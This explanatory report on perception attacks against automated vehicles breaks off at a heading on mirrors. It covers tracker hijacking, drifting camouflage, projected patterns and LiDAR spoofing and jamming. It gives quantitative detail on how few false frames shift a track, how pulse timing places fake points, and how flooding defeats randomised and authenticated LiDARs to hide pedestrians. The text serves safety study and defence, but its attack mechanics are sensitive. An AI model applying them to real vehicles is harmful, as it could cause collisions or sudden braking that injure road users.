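# Perception attacks that move objects into or out of a vehicle's path: the safety hazards and how they are assessed

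## How does a driverless car decide that something is in its path?

In an automated vehicle, software does some or all of the steering, accelerating and braking. It relies on an estimate of which objects are nearby, where they are and how they move. Engineers call the sensors and programs that produce this estimate *perception*, and the program that uses it to choose a path and speed the *planner*. A perception attack is a deliberate attempt to corrupt the estimate, for example with a printed pattern on the back of a car that causes a camera-based model to misjudge where that car is. The *ego vehicle*, meaning the vehicle whose perception is under discussion, may then brake for an obstacle that does not exist or drive into a real one that is missing from the estimate.

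How much such an error matters depends partly on whether a person is watching the road. *Levels of Automation*, a summary by the US road-safety regulator NHTSA, describes the usual scale from Level 0 to Level 5. Up to Level 2, the human drives and monitors the road, even while the system steers and brakes. At Level 3, the system drives, but a human must be ready to take over on request. A Level 4 system needs no human driver within a limited service area, and a Level 5 system needs none anywhere. NHTSA states that every vehicle now on sale in the United States requires the driver's full attention, so privately owned cars there are at Level 2 or below. Some taxi fleets do operate without drivers. Waymo, the largest-scale example in this report, had covered more than 270 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026.

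An attentive driver can press the accelerator when the car brakes for nothing, or brake for a pedestrian the software missed, but a driverless car has no such backup. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) therefore counts crash avoidance as part of what the automated system must do at Levels 3 to 5.

### One parked car, from sensor to brakes

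Suppose a driverless car is travelling at 50 km/h and another car is parked at the kerb 40 metres ahead. The centre of the parked car is 3 metres to the right of the centre of the driverless car's path. Both cars are 2 metres wide, so the driverless car will pass with a gap of 1 metre and should drive on.

Cameras, LiDAR and radar may all detect a parked car. LiDAR measures distance by timing reflected laser pulses, which gives the car's three-dimensional shape. Cameras capture details that shape doesn't show, such as the colour of a traffic light or the text of a sign. Radar measures speed and works through rain, fog and dust that obscure a camera's view. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) calls this combination indispensable, though some other developers rely mainly on cameras.

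A *detector* then searches each camera image or laser scan for objects. Autoware's *Perception component reference implementation design* describes this step in a current open-source driving system. By default, a neural network uses LiDAR data alone to detect vehicles, pedestrians and other road users in a square reaching about 77 metres from the vehicle in each direction. A simpler routine groups neighbouring laser points into clusters. For the parked car, the output is a box with a position, a size, an orientation and the label "car". The detector processes each scan separately, and its output contains no history.

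The *tracker* links the boxes from successive scans into one object, a *track*, with an identity and an estimated velocity. In Autoware, it is also the main place where data from different sensors is combined. Up to twelve detectors can feed the tracker, each through its own channel. The settings for each channel specify whether its detections may start a new track and whether its sizes and orientations are reliable. A single channel that is allowed to start tracks can therefore introduce an object without a second sensor confirming it. Other designs combine the raw data earlier, inside one neural network, so there is only one set of boxes to track.

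Autoware's prediction module then extends each track into the future along the lanes of a stored map. It predicts that a parked car will stay where it is if the car's estimated speed is zero, but that it will enter the lane if the estimate has it moving towards the road. Autoware's *obstacle cruise planner*, an older planning module, classed a vehicle as cutting in when its predicted path overlapped the ego vehicle's for long enough.

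The planner compares all this with the vehicle's planned path. Autoware's obstacle-stop module mainly tests whether the object's sideways distance from that path is less than a set margin. For objects outside the margin, it also checks where they are predicted to be shortly. If an object qualifies, the module inserts a stop point a safe distance before it and calculates the braking required. It cancels the stop if the braking would be too hard, because it is not designed for sudden emergency stops. Control software turns the resulting speed plan into brake commands, and the brakes take effect after a further delay.

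The driverless car does not stop for a parked car that is a metre clear of its path if the margin is smaller than that. If the parked car's box is moved a metre to the left, the same rule makes the driverless car stop.

In Autoware's *Perception component design*, the planner receives both the list of tracked objects and the laser points that remain after the ground is removed, which are a cruder record of where solid objects are. An object that the detector misses may still reach the planner as a group of points.

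### How the tracker works

Trackers solve two problems that a planner would have if it acted on each frame separately. The planner would brake and release continually, because detectors make mistakes from one frame to the next. For example, a detector may mistake a shadow for a pedestrian in a single image, or miss a van for two frames when it is behind a lamp post. The planner would also lack velocities, since one image does not show how fast a car is going.

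Most trackers follow a simple scheme, and *Simple Online and Realtime Tracking* (Bewley, Ge and colleagues, 2016) presents a minimal version of it. Each track records an object's position, size and velocity. When a new frame arrives, the tracker predicts where each object should now be, matches the newly detected boxes to those predictions, and corrects the matched tracks.

The prediction and correction use a Kalman filter, a method that Rudolf Kalman published in 1960 for estimating a changing quantity from noisy measurements. For the sideways position of one object it comes down to two lines:

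predicted position = last position + estimated speed × time since the last frame

new position = predicted position + K × (detected position − predicted position)

The factor K lies between 0 and 1 and sets how far the detection pulls the estimate away from the prediction. The noisier the engineers assume the detector to be, the lower K is, and the more the track keeps to its earlier course instead of following each new box.

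The parked car, for example, is tracked at 3.0 metres from the centre of the path with a speed of zero, and a detection arrives at 2.8 metres. With K at 0.5, the new position estimate is 2.9 metres. The filter also uses the mismatch to correct the speed. Moving 0.2 metres between frames a thirtieth of a second apart would require a sideways speed of 6 metres per second. The filter adopts only a fraction of this, but it now tracks the parked car as moving towards the road, and its next prediction will place the car slightly closer. In normal driving, the following detections correct the estimate.

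The tracker matches boxes by their overlap, usually measured as *intersection over union*, the area that two boxes share divided by the area they cover together. Identical boxes in the same place score 1, and boxes that do not touch score 0. If a box 2 metres wide lies 0.5 metres to the side of its predicted position, the score is 1.5/2.5, or 0.6. If it lies 1.5 metres to the side, the score is 0.5/3.5, or about 0.14. The tracker looks for the set of pairings with the best total score, usually with the Hungarian algorithm, and rejects any pair that scores below a minimum. Autoware also sets limits on distance and object size.

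Some boxes find no track, and some tracks find no box. Two thresholds govern what happens to them:

- The *hit count* (H) is the number of consecutive frames in which an object must be detected before the tracker creates a track for it. It protects against false detections, which seldom recur in the same place for long.
- The *reserved age* (R) is the number of frames without a matching detection after which the tracker deletes a track. It protects against missed detections. Until R runs out, the tracker moves the object forward at its last estimated velocity, with no correction.

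Jia, Lu and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling Detection Alone is Not Enough*, take from earlier tracking research a recommended setting of H = 6 and R = 60 for a camera running at 30 frames per second. An object must then appear for 0.2 seconds before it counts, and a track survives for 2 seconds after its last match. Actual systems vary a good deal:

| Tracker setting | Before a track counts | Before deletion |
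|---|---|---|
| Recommended setting in Jia and colleagues | 6 frames (0.2 s) | 60 frames (2 s) |
| Shorter setting that Jia and colleagues also tested | 2 frames (0.07 s) | 5 frames (0.17 s) |
| Bewley and colleagues | a probation period | 1 frame |
| Autoware defaults | 3 measurements | 1 s |

The Autoware row combines two versions of the software. The one-second lifetime is a default in Autoware's *multi_object_tracker*, while three measurements is the point at which a 2025 build of Autoware's tracker treats a track as confident. Bewley and colleagues chose the shortest possible deletion time partly because constant velocity poorly describes how people and vehicles move, so uncorrected predictions soon become inaccurate. Jia and colleagues note that deployed systems usually use smaller values than 6 and 60.

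Both thresholds cause delays. With the recommended setting, a newly visible object is missing from the track list for 0.2 seconds, in which a car at 50 km/h travels nearly 3 metres. A track can persist for 2 seconds, or 28 metres of travel, even if its object has gone or was never where the track put it. These delays allow *tracker hijacking*, an attack in which a few false detections pull an existing track away from its object.

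### Systems without a list of objects

The sequence above is a *modular* design, in which separate programs pass explicit results to each other. Errors in perception carry through to planning and control, a known weakness that *Vision-Language-Action Models for Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes. The main alternative is an *end-to-end* driving model, which developers train as a whole to turn sensor data into a path or into steering and braking commands. In its purest form, the model has no step that lists the objects around the car.

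In practice, modular and end-to-end systems overlap. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Guan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) notes that many influential end-to-end systems keep some internal structure, such as a map of occupied space or a set of candidate objects. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a model that the company trains end to end but that still outputs objects, so that a separate layer can check the planned path. Tesla and the British developer Wayve present their systems as single networks, but Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than people think* suggests that both may play down how modular their systems are.

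For the study of attacks, the difference mostly affects what an investigator can observe. If the system produces an object list, the investigator can check whether the parked car is on it and in the right place. Without a list, H and R may have no counterpart, and the error may show up only as a strange path or an unexplained stop. Such a system can still be attacked, since it depends on the same sensors.

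### Four ways for the lane to be wrong

If a system lists objects, an attacker can falsify what it detects in the vehicle's path in four ways. *Object insertion* makes the system report an object that does not exist, and *object removal* makes it fail to report one that does. A *move-in attack* makes a real object outside the path appear to enter it, while a *move-out attack* makes a real object in the path appear to leave it.

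| Attack | Really in the path | Reported in the path |
|---|---|---|
| Object insertion | nothing | an object that exists nowhere |
| Object removal | an object | nothing |
| Move-in | nothing | a real object from beside the path |
| Move-out | an object | nothing; the object appears beside the path |

Within the lane, then, a move-in has the same result as an insertion, and a move-out has the same result as a removal. *Fault-Tolerant Perception for Automated Driving* (Buerkle, Geissler and colleagues, 2021) notes that a large position error can count as both a false detection and a missed one. If perception reports the parked car in the middle of the lane, there is a false object in the lane and a missed object at the kerb. With a small error, the reported box still overlaps the real car, so anyone comparing the two would treat them as the same object. The paper says that position errors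 typically become critical at about 1 metre, which is enough to assign a vehicle to the wrong lane or place a pedestrian on the wrong side of the kerb.

An object's reported velocity can also be wrong. If a parked car is reported in its true position but with a false speed towards the road, the prediction software will forecast it entering the vehicle's path, which makes the error a move-in.

An *error* is a difference between what perception reports and what is there. A *hazard* is a situation on the road that could injure someone, and *harm* is the injury or damage. In the move-in case that Jia and colleagues describe, a patch on a parked vehicle shifts its box towards the centre of the road, and the error is the tracker's report that the vehicle is cutting in. The hazard is the driverless car's emergency stop with another car close behind. The harm is any injury that follows if the second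 car cannot stop in time. On an empty road, the same error and stop would injure nobody. If the patch had shifted the box away from the road, the car would have driven past as it should. Jia and colleagues counted the attack as a success when the vehicle's true box no longer matched any existing track after the attack ended. They tested it on recorded video, so no car braked and their success rates measure errors rather than hazards or harm.

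## How can a few false detections shift a tracked object into or out of the lane?

With the recommended tracker settings, it is hard to remove a car from the tracker's list by stopping the detector from finding it, because the tracker keeps a track for 60 frames without a detection and a single detection in that time restarts the count. Jia and colleagues calculate that such an attack must succeed in more than 98% of frames. The road test they cite as the best so far had reached 72%.

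Tracker hijacking needs far fewer frames than an attack that only removes detections. The attacker gives the track a wrong detection, and the tracker's motion estimate carries the error into later frames.

### From one false box to a drifting track

Suppose an attacker has placed a pattern on the back of a parked car. The pattern suppresses the detector's true box and creates a similar box slightly nearer the road. The attack then runs as follows:

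1. The tracker receives the shifted box and no other box nearby. The shifted box overlaps the predicted position well enough to match, so the tracker assigns it to the parked car's track.
2. The filter moves the track towards the shifted box and, because the position has changed, also gives the track a sideways speed.
3. In the next frames, the pattern only has to suppress the true box. The track receives no correction and continues at its false speed.
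4. The attack ends, and the detector finds the car where it has been all along. If the track has drifted far enough, the true box no longer matches it.
5. The tracker handles the true box as a possible new object and waits H frames before creating a track for it. Meanwhile, it keeps the old track moving until R frames have passed without a match.

A shift towards the road produces a move-in. Applying the same method to a car ahead, but with a shift towards the kerb, produces a move-out.

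The false box must be far enough from the real car to move the track away from it, or the tracker will match the track to the true box again. But if the shift is too large, the tracker rejects the false box and the track keeps its old course. Jia and colleagues therefore search for the farthest position at which the false box still matches the track. They also require the box to overlap the pattern, since a pattern affects nearby detections more easily.

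A milder version of this happens without any attacker. *Mesh-SORT* (2023) describes a detector that draws an inaccurate box around a partly hidden object. The Kalman filter incorporates the error, which then grows while the object is fully hidden. The paper proposes storing the velocity from a few frames earlier and returning to it when detections stop.

### A worked example

A real Kalman filter recalculates its weights in every frame, but a simpler filter with fixed weights gives an idea of the size of the effect. The simpler filter corrects the position with the weight K, as before, and the speed with a second weight G, the *velocity gain*:

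new speed = old speed + G × (detected position − predicted position) ÷ time between frames

In this example, the parked car's centre is 3 metres to the right of the driverless car's path, the camera runs at 30 frames per second, K is 0.5 and G is 0.2. In one frame, the false box appears 0.5 metres nearer the road. The track moves 0.25 metres and acquires a sideways speed of 0.2 × 0.5 × 30, or 3 metres per second. If no detection corrects the track, it moves another 1.8 metres in the next 0.6 seconds, for a total of about 2 metres. The reported car now blocks about half the width of the driverless car's path. The planner may react even earlier, because a speed of 3 metres per second towards the road already implies a cut-in.

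A small shift becomes a high speed because the time between frames is short. At 10 frames per second, the same shift and gain would give only 1 metre per second. *Observation-Centric SORT* (2022) identifies this as a general weakness of simple trackers. Objects usually move only a few pixels between frames, so on high-frame-rate video a little noise in position adds a lot of noise to the velocity estimate. The error then accumulates until the filter receives a new detection.

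The track drifts 2 metres only if the true box stays suppressed. If the true box returns in the next frame, the track is only 0.35 metres from the real car. The overlap score is 0.70, so the tracker matches the two and the attack fails. Suppose the tracker rejects scores below 0.3, which means that cars 2 metres wide no longer match when they are more than about 1.1 metres apart. After a single shift of 0.5 metres, the attacker would have to suppress the true box for eight more frames. A box shifted by 1 metre still matches the track, with a score of 0.33, and gives it a false speed of 6 metres per second. The attacker then needs only two more frames of suppression, for a total of three frames.

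The false speed is proportional to the weight that the filter gives to new detections. For the 0.5-metre shift:

| Velocity gain (G) | False sideways speed | Further drift in 0.6 s |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.75 m/s | 0.45 m |
| 0.1 | 1.5 m/s | 0.9 m |
| 0.2 | 3 m/s | 1.8 m |
| 0.4 | 6 m/s | 3.6 m |

In a Kalman filter, engineers control this weight through the *measurement noise covariance*, their estimate of how noisy the detector is. Jia and colleagues found hijacking a little harder at high values, which give new boxes less weight. But lower values did not always make hijacking easier. In their tests, a single attacked frame was enough in 50% of cases at a covariance of 0.1, but in only 30% at 0.01, where the filter follows detections more closely. Raising the covariance also makes the tracker slower to register a car that really does cut in.

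The values of R and H determine what the planner receives afterwards. With R at 60 frames, the track in the 0.5-metre example enters the driverless car's path after about a quarter of a second, crosses it, and leaves on the far side more than a second later. With R at 5 frames, the tracker deletes the track while its box is still 0.25 metres short of the path. In that case, only the prediction software could report a conflict.

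The effect of a move-out is shorter because the real car regains a track after H frames. If the attacker uses the 1-metre shift and two frames of suppression on a car directly ahead, and H is 6 frames, the hijacked track clears the lane in the same frame that the new track appears, so the lane never looks empty. The planner still briefly receives a false report that the car ahead is moving aside. A longer effect would require a faster drift or a longer or repeated attack.

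### Tests on recorded driving video

Jia and colleagues introduced tracker hijacking in 2019. They drew 100 clips at random from Berkeley Deep Drive, a public collection of driving video, and picked 20 by hand, ten with a parked vehicle suitable for a move-in and ten with a moving vehicle suitable for a move-out. Their detector was YOLOv3, a widely used camera model, and their tracker combined a Kalman filter with matching by overlap.

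On average, hijacking took two to three consecutive attacked frames at normal covariance settings, regardless of the values of R and H. With three attacked frames, the success rate was nearly 100%. An attack that only erased detections succeeded at most about 25% of the time unless it lasted for all R frames. These shorter erasure attacks sometimes worked because the camera vehicle changed direction while the object was missing, so the object's box no longer lined up with the prediction when it was detected again.

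Moving an object into the lane generally took fewer frames than moving one out. A parked car already has a velocity relative to the approaching vehicle, and the attacker's false velocity differs more sharply from that velocity. The tracker then has more difficulty matching the car's true bounding box when it returns.

These rates don't measure how often the hijacked track reached or left the lane, because an attack counted as a success once the true box matched no existing track. This helps explain why R and H barely affected the results, even though they strongly affect how long a false obstacle remains.

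The near-100% figure also depends on more control over the detector than the published method gives. According to *ControlLoc* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2025), the 2019 researchers positioned the false boxes by hand instead of taking the positions from the detector's output. Qi Alfred Chen co-wrote both papers. When the 2025 team generated patterns with the method in the 2019 paper's appendix, the attack succeeded in 20.69% of digital tests and in none of the tests with a real car.

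The method failed because erasing the true box and creating a false one interfered with each other. When the settings favoured erasing the true box, the target disappeared altogether. When they favoured the false box, the detector kept the true box or reported several. The 2019 result is therefore strong evidence that trackers can lose an object after three wrong boxes, but weak evidence that an attacker could produce those boxes on a road. Ma and colleagues later produced them on a real car, using a new method and a monitor instead of a printed pattern.

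### Trackers that follow appearance

The hijacking described so far works through the velocity estimate, but some trackers do not estimate velocity. A *Siamese* tracker starts from an image of one chosen object. In each new frame, a neural network produces a heatmap marking the areas that resemble the object, and the tracker places its box within the marked area.

*Physical Hijacking Attacks against Object Trackers* (Muller, Man and colleagues, 2022) presents AttrackZone, an attack on such trackers. It projects noise patterns onto suitable surfaces, such as a wall, a road sign or the back of a truck. The patterns draw the heatmap away from the object, and the box follows. The researchers counted a move-out as successful when the box no longer overlapped its original region. For a move-in, the box had to reach the horizontal centre of the image. Meeting either criterion is closer to a hazard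 than a lost match is, because the box must move a long way.

The average success rate was 95.5% on 15 digitally altered benchmark videos and 91.1% on 15 simulated scenes. In physical tests, it was 89% with patterns prepared in advance and 80.8% with patterns computed live. The physical samples were small, with nine prepared attacks for each of three tracker models and 22 live attacks in total. A few of the tests involved pedestrians and security cameras instead of vehicles. All the rates measure where the tracker placed its box in the video, not how a vehicle would have responded.

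A successful attack typically took 10 to 100 frames, or 0.3 to 3 seconds of continuous projection, compared with two or three frames in Jia and colleagues' tests. The stricter criterion explains part of the difference. Another likely reason is that a Siamese tracker has no speed estimate that an attack could falsify to keep the box moving, so the pattern has to guide it the whole way.

Projection attacks also depend on the surrounding light. Half of the prepared physical attacks that failed did so because other light, such as the tail lights of the vehicle ahead, washed out the projected pattern. Daytime attacks would need a much more powerful projector. In one example with LiDAR, the camera tracker lost the object, but the LiDAR still detected it in its original place.

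Researchers disagree about how much this matters for driverless cars. Ma and colleagues argue that driving systems use a different kind of tracker because they have to follow many objects at once, and that AttrackZone does not work on it. To fool such a tracker, an attacker must keep the false box close to the previous box and also suppress the true one. Muller and colleagues anticipated this objection, replying that some commercial systems run a separate Siamese tracker for each object, and they expect the attack to work there too. They left that test for future work, so their measurements apply directly only to systems that follow a single object.

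### A fixed pattern that makes a car seem to drift

A projector or monitor can change its pattern from frame to frame. In *Still Camouflage, Moving Illusion*, Ju, Zhang and colleagues (2026) achieve a similar effect with fixed camouflage. As a driverless car approaches a camouflaged vehicle, its viewing angle changes. The researchers optimise the camouflage so that each new angle produces a slightly larger position error in the same direction.

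In this attack, the detector keeps reporting a box of plausible size and confidence for the vehicle, but the box moves towards the lane. The tracker correctly matches each box to the vehicle and calculates a sideways speed that the vehicle does not have. The attacker does not need to suppress a true box or exploit the delays that H and R create.

Ju and colleagues tested the idea on 220 scenes from nuScenes, a public dataset of driving recordings, by rendering the camouflage onto vehicles in the images. They used three detectors that estimate three-dimensional positions from six cameras. The detections then went through two alternative sets of tracking, prediction and planning software, A and B. In the main test, the target was an SUV or a saloon car ahead on the right, travelling in the same direction, and the researchers evaluated each camouflage on scenes that they had not used to design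 it. The averages were:

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Displacement of the box in three successive frames | 0.12 m, 0.29 m, 0.52 m |
| Scenes in which the displacement grew in every frame | 70.8% |
| Error in the target's predicted path | 2.84 m (A), 3.02 m (B) |
| Closest distance between that prediction and the ego vehicle's original planned path | 1.67 m (A), 1.48 m (B) |
| Scenes with hard braking, at 3 m/s² or more | 55.3% (A), 62.2% (B) |

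The prediction software extended the false motion into the future, so an error of half a metre in position became an error of about 3 metres in the predicted path. In one scene, the box had moved 0.91 metres by the third frame and the predicted path came within 0.18 metres of the vehicle's planned path, which triggered hard braking. In another, the planner abandoned an overtaking manoeuvre.

The steadiness of the drift seems to matter as well as its size. In a separate comparison, the researchers removed the requirement that the displacement grow in even steps. The average displacement in the third frame fell by a quarter, from 0.68 to 0.51 metres. Hard braking fell by more than half with software A, from 57.5% to 26.7% of scenes, and by just over a third with software B, from 65.0% to 41.7%.

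The paper's headline success rate of 87.5% comes from a test on the same eight van scenes that the researchers used to design the camouflage, which made it easier than the main test. The main test also used favourable conditions, because the researchers selected scenes in which the target was near the planned path and the viewing angle changed substantially.

The attacker also needs to know which detector the car uses. Camouflage designed for one detector moved the box by 0.43 to 0.68 metres on that detector, but by at most 0.13 metres on either of the others. It transferred better between vehicle types: camouflage made for a saloon moved the box by 0.35 metres on an SUV, and camouflage made for an SUV moved it by 0.34 metres on a saloon. All of these tests used recorded images and software, so it is not known whether paint on a real vehicle would have the same effect despite dirt, glare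 and imperfect printing.

### Many false boxes instead of one

An attacker can also disrupt tracking without shifting any particular object's tracked position. In *Adversarial Tracking*, Wu, Chan and colleagues (2026) tested four trackers with the detectors YOLOv3 and YOLOv4 in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. The paper's subtitle refers to attacks on image sensors, but the researchers altered the image pixels digitally. One version of the attack computed a new alteration for every frame, while the other applied a single alteration to all frames.

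The alterations made the detectors report large numbers of objects that did not exist. One of the paper's measures is *multiple object tracking accuracy*:

accuracy = 1 − (missed objects + false objects + identity switches) ÷ real objects

A perfect tracker scores 100%, and the score turns negative when errors outnumber real objects. The worst result was −772.6%, or almost nine errors for every real object. A second measure, HOTA, combines detection accuracy with the consistency of identities. Under the frame-by-frame attack, it fell from 53–56% to 15–17% with YOLOv3. With YOLOv4, it fell to 25–27%.

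A tracker filters out brief errors much better than lasting ones. This explains why Wu and colleagues conclude that disturbing the detector alone is enough to compromise a tracker, in apparent contradiction to Jia and colleagues. Jia and colleagues tried to make one object lose its track within a few frames. Wu and colleagues disturbed 300 consecutive frames on each of seven maps, and false boxes that persist that long can pass the hit count. Their trackers, too, were largely unaffected in the initial frames, when false boxes were still rare.

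The drop in scores is also weak evidence that the attack could move an object into or out of the lane. When the same alteration was applied to every frame, YOLOv3 mostly reported birds and YOLOv4 mostly chairs. Wu and colleagues note that driving systems, which mainly track vehicles, would often filter out such small, dense boxes. They did not try to move a chosen vehicle sideways, and they did not measure braking or steering.

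### Which of these attacks need a tracker?

The hijacking attack of Jia and colleagues depends completely on an explicit tracker. It uses the matching rule to attach the false box, the velocity estimate to move the track, and H and R to make the effect last. The attack in *Physical ID-Transfer Attacks against Multi-Object Tracking via Adversarial Trajectory* (2025) has the same dependence, because it makes a tracker swap the identities it has assigned to two objects. In the paper's example, two pedestrians are walking parallel to the road. After a swap, the software may stop the car because it predicts that one of them is about to enter the vehicle's path. AttrackZone also needs a tracker, but one that follows an object by its appearance.

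The camouflage attack depends less on the tracker's design because the detector produces the false positions. The attack needs only a later stage that infers motion from a series of positions. The detector also produces the false boxes in Wu and colleagues' study, although their scores are meaningless without tracks.

An end-to-end driving model may have no matching rule and no H or R, so hijacking in its original form would have nothing to act on. The model might still respond to a vehicle whose appearance suggests steady sideways motion. Ju and colleagues argue that such models also rely on consistent perception over time, but tested only systems with separate tracking, prediction and planning.

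## How can an object be inserted or removed outright?

Tracker hijacking starts from a real object that the software is already following. An attacker who interferes with the sensor itself doesn't need one. Much of the research on this concerns LiDAR, which waits for the echo of each laser pulse and calculates:

distance = speed of light × time until the echo ÷ 2

A LiDAR pulse takes about 267 billionths of a second to reach a car 40 metres away and return. While waiting for the echo, a conventional LiDAR treats any light of the right wavelength as an echo, whatever its source.

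### False points and missing points

An attacker inserts an object by sending pulses that reach the LiDAR when the object's echoes would. A pulse that arrives 133 billionths of a second after the LiDAR fires produces a point 20 metres away. If enough points form the shape of a car's rear, the detector reports a car. An error of 10 billionths of a second moves a point by 1.5 metres, so the attacker must know exactly when the LiDAR will fire next and in which direction. This is feasible on older spinning LiDARs because they fire in a fixed sequence.

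Sato, Hayakawa and colleagues (2023), in *LiDAR Spoofing Meets the New-Gen*, describe how attacks that insert false objects developed. The first, in 2015, sent the LiDAR's own pulses back and could not place an object nearer than the attacker's device. Later groups synchronised their pulses with the scan and inserted about 10 points, then 60, then 200. A full scan of a car close ahead has about 2,000 points, so these attacks depended on detectors that report a car from very few points. Sato and colleagues inserted more than 6,000 points in shapes of their choice. They had this control over only one LiDAR, an older model that most earlier studies had also used.

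One of the two main ways to hide a real object with laser pulses is to replace its echoes with false ones that the sensor will discard. LiDARs ignore anything closer than a minimum distance, so Cao, Bhupathiraju and colleagues (2022), in *You Can't See Me*, made false echoes that appeared to come from inside that distance. The sensor discarded these and lost the genuine echoes, so it recorded nothing. This attack needs the same accurate timing as an insertion, and the researchers tested it on a target moving at no more than 5 km/h. It is now mainly of historical interest, because it did not work on any of the five newer LiDARs that Sato and colleagues (2023) examined.

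The other way is to flood the receiver with pulses at a much higher rate than the LiDAR's own. The attacker doesn't need to know when the LiDAR fires, because a false pulse nearly always arrives while the sensor is waiting for an echo. The sensor then records a random distance in each direction, and the object's shape breaks up into scattered points. In an outdoor test, this hid five cars from a detector for more than 10 seconds. *Neural Reconstruction of LiDAR Point Clouds under Jamming Attacks via Full-Waveform Representation* (2026) describes the remaining data as almost random noise that makes the original scene hard to recover. The noise may reveal an attack, but it doesn't show where the hidden cars are.

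### What newer LiDARs change

Many newer LiDARs have features that manufacturers added to prevent interference between neighbouring sensors. *Timing randomisation* varies the interval between firings. With *pulse authentication*, also called fingerprinting, the sensor typically sends pulses in pairs with a varying gap and accepts only echoes with the expected gap.

Timing randomisation hinders insertion more than removal. An attacker who cannot predict when the LiDAR will fire next cannot control where a false point will appear. On the five LiDARs that Sato and colleagues (2023) measured, the typical error in a false point's position ranged from 1.5 to 110 metres. They simulated insertion against five detectors, counting a success if any reported box overlapped the intended position. Success rates were 80–100% without randomisation and averaged 16–34% with it. Removal by flooding still works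 because the false points can land anywhere. For the randomised LiDAR that they modelled, removal success fell by 35% on average.

Authentication, by contrast, initially hindered removal much more than insertion. On the authenticated LiDAR in the 2023 study, only about 100 false points got through. These were still enough to fool most detectors when randomly selected from a car-shaped pattern, so insertion success fell by only 3% on average. Hiding a car requires removing nearly all its points, and removal success fell by 63%. In simulated driving at 40 km/h, none of the removal attacks on this LiDAR caused a collision.

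A later attack overcame much of this protection. Sato, Suzuki and colleagues (2025), in *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle*, concentrated the false pulses when the LiDAR was scanning the target, so more of them matched the expected gap by chance. The attack erased 96% and 100% of the points in a region 20 degrees wide on two authenticated LiDARs, while ordinary flooding erased about 20% at most. The claim that newer LiDARs hinder insertion more than removal therefore rests mainly on timing randomisation.

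Stronger authentication may restore some protection. *A Secure dToF LiDAR SoC with Dual-Domain Fingerprinting and Event-Driven AFE Circuit* (Nonaka, Matsuno and colleagues, 2026) describes a defence that varies the relative strength of the two pulses as well as the gap between them. Under a flooding attack on a prototype, 73% of measurements remained correct with the defence and none without it. The researchers worked indoors, applied the check afterwards to recorded data, and did not test it against the 2025 attack.

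An attack's success also depends on the detector, because some detectors need much less evidence than others. In the 2023 study, one detector design trained on the nuScenes dataset reported a car from as few as 10 points. It reported the false car in every test, even with randomised timing, but hiding a real car from it was also harder. The version trained by the developers of Apollo, a Chinese driving system, rejected most false cars, but real cars were easier to hide from it.

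Zhang, Panse and colleagues (2026), in *ATLAS*, found a similar trade-off when they simulated both attacks on recorded driving data. Of the nine detectors they tested, those that performed better on unaltered data tended to resist removal better but insertion worse. One likely cause is that developers often train detectors by pasting recorded objects into other scenes, which resembles an insertion attack. Inserting the densest false vehicles at a fixed place on the road succeeded in 32–54% of cases. Removal succeeded in 94–100% of cases when the attack erased every point in a 20-degree sector, and in 50–77% when it covered 60 degrees but left a tenth of the points. They judged both attacks by a box overlap of 0.7, so a removal could count as successful even if the detector still reported the vehicle in slightly the wrong place.

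### Attacks on a car at up to 60 km/h

Until 2025, researchers had tested LiDAR attacks only on stationary or slow-moving targets. Sato and colleagues (2025) built a roadside device that automatically tracks an approaching LiDAR. They tested it on a private road against a car with a LiDAR on its roof, at speeds from 10 to 60 km/h. The attack began when the car was up to 110 metres from the device. They tried to hide a pedestrian standing 10 metres from the device and 2 metres to the side of the lane.

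The researchers attacked two newer LiDARs, using ordinary flooding against the Livox Horizon, which has randomised timing, and the concentrated attack against the Hesai AT128, which has authentication. The table shows how often the detector missed the pedestrian. With the LiDAR under attack, the figures are ranges across six speeds, with four runs at each speed.

| Distance to pedestrian | Horizon, attack | Horizon, no attack | AT128, attack | AT128, no attack |
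|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60–70 m | 100% | 24% | 100% | 0% |
| 50–60 m | 100% | 6% | 100% | 0% |
| 40–50 m | 100% | 11% | 81–100% | 30% |
| 30–40 m | 100% | 0% | 73–87% | 47% |
| 20–30 m | 96–100% | 0% | 40–50% | 51% |
| 10–20 m | 76–97% | 0% | 61–72% | 50% |
| 0–10 m | 59–93% | 50% | 27–44% | 68% |

The Horizon results are strong evidence that flooding can hide a pedestrian from a fast-moving LiDAR. Between 20 and 40 metres, the detector found the pedestrian every time without an attack and almost never during one. The attack was no less effective at higher speeds. The researchers emphasise the 20-metre mark because they take it as the braking distance at 60 km/h, not counting the distance covered during the reaction time.

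The AT128 results are equally clear beyond 50 metres but much weaker nearer the pedestrian. This sensor and detector were already unreliable at close range without an attack, with a detection rate of only 49% at 20–30 metres and 53% at 30–40 metres. At 20–30 metres, the detector missed the pedestrian about as often without the attack as with it. Sato and colleagues attribute the attack's lower success at close range to scans in which their device failed to register the LiDAR's laser and so did not fire.

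They also tested insertion at 60 km/h, using an older LiDAR with a predictable scan. A false wall averaged about 1,000 points when it was 20–30 metres ahead and about 250 at 50–60 metres. These point counts do not show how often a detector would have reported an obstacle.

A person drove the car on a straight, flat road in all these runs, so the results concern perception and do not show whether an automated vehicle would have braked.

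### Tests with the software in control

Sato and colleagues (2025) then attacked a small development vehicle run by an older version of Autoware. Without an attack, the vehicle stopped 7 metres from an inflatable mock car the size of an SUV. Under a flooding attack, it drove into the mock car at about 5 km/h. In a separate test, it approached a false wall at 15 km/h, stopped in front of it and stayed there for as long as the attack lasted.

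In these tests, false laser pulses led to a collision or an unneeded stop, but the low speeds limit what can be concluded. Braking at 6 m/s², a vehicle needs less than 20 centimetres to stop from 5 km/h and about 23 metres from 60 km/h. At the higher speed, the attack would have to take effect much farther away and follow a faster target. The Horizon results suggest that this is possible, but they come from a different sensor on a vehicle driven by a human. In the false-wall test, the vehicle was travelling at 15 km/h, from which it can stop in about 1.5 metres, so the test does not show whether it would brake hard enough at normal speeds to endanger a car behind it.

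The vehicle's LiDAR was also an older model, and its detector was a simple routine that groups neighbouring points. Sato and colleagues did not combine high speed, a newer LiDAR and automated control in a single test. They also did not test the LiDARs in Waymo's vehicles, which are not sold to the public and may have other protections.

### Mirrors

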